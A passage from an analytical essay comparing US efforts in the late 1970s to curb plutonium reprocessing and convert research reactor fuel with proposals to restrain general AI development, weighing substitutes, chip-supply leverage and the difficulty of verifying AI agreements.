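The two efforts required very different sacrifices. A reactor operator who converted kept a working reactor and the same staff, and could run nearly the same experiments. France, Japan or West Germany would have had to give up an industry, existing contracts and a plan for future energy independence. In the decision model's terms, reactor operators saw little extra value in the dangerous option, and the new fuels reduced it further, while governments that planned to build breeders saw a lot of extra value in it.

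How good the substitute was also depended on what the rival wanted. In 1980, low-enriched uranium was as good as plutonium for producing electricity but worse for independence, because a country that gave up reprocessing would rely more on foreign uranium, and possibly on American enrichment. Carter was asking countries to trust the United States as a supplier just as Congress was giving it new powers to interrupt supplies. Smith warned his colleagues that allies saw the United States as an "unreliable supplier".

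Leverage is a less clear-cut explanation, because the United States controlled the fuel in both cases. Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council calculated in 1980 that the United States controlled more than half of the spent fuel available to the new French and British plants and nearly all of the fuel for Japan's. He thought strict use of this power could make the plants a doubtful investment. Smith thought American influence was shrinking as other suppliers appeared, and feared serious damage to alliances.

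The United States had strong leverage over Japan but was reluctant to use it on a matter the Japanese prime minister called life or death. It could press a laboratory much harder, because few prime ministers would risk a quarrel over one research reactor. Leverage worked when the substitute fuel had already made the demand modest, but not where a rival could buy the original fuel from someone else.

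### How far the comparison applies to AI

The comparison with AI does not come from any of the works on these nuclear programs. A weather service choosing between a specialized forecasting model and a general one resembles an operator of a research reactor. The weather service has one job, the specialized model does it well, and the service would lose little by agreeing to use nothing else. A government that wants general AI for military strength and independence is more like Japan or France in 1977. It may agree that today's specialized systems are excellent and still refuse to give up the option of general AI in the future.

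Advanced chips could serve the role that enriched fuel did, since the United States and its allies control much of the supply. But the reprocessing case suggests that using that control can create distrust. Japan and the Europeans, though American allies, suspected the United States of using nuclear trade to hold them back, and China already sees American calls for restraint, combined with chip restrictions, as an attempt to keep it behind.

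The comparison is limited because an AI agreement would be harder to verify than a change of reactor fuel. Inspectors can weigh and seal nuclear fuel, and a research reactor's old core leaves the country in a guarded container. Trained AI models are software, which people can copy in secret. Inspectors could count chips and data centers, but the same machines can train a general model or a specialized one, and better methods may reduce the number of chips a general model needs.

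General AI may also offer much more than reprocessing ever did. Some officials and researchers expect the first country to build superintelligence to dominate the world, which nobody expected of the first country with a successful breeder. Breeders mostly lost money, whereas general models already bring in tens of billions of dollars a year. If Carter couldn't persuade his allies to give up a technology with modest prospects, a good example alone is unlikely to persuade a rival to give up general AI.

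The campaigners have one advantage, which is that an AI system nobody could control would also threaten the country that built it. A government that came to believe this would have a reason to stop that the French and Japanese governments never had. France and Japan did not think their own reprocessing plants would harm them. The danger they were asked to reduce was mainly that another country or a terrorist group would get a bomb.
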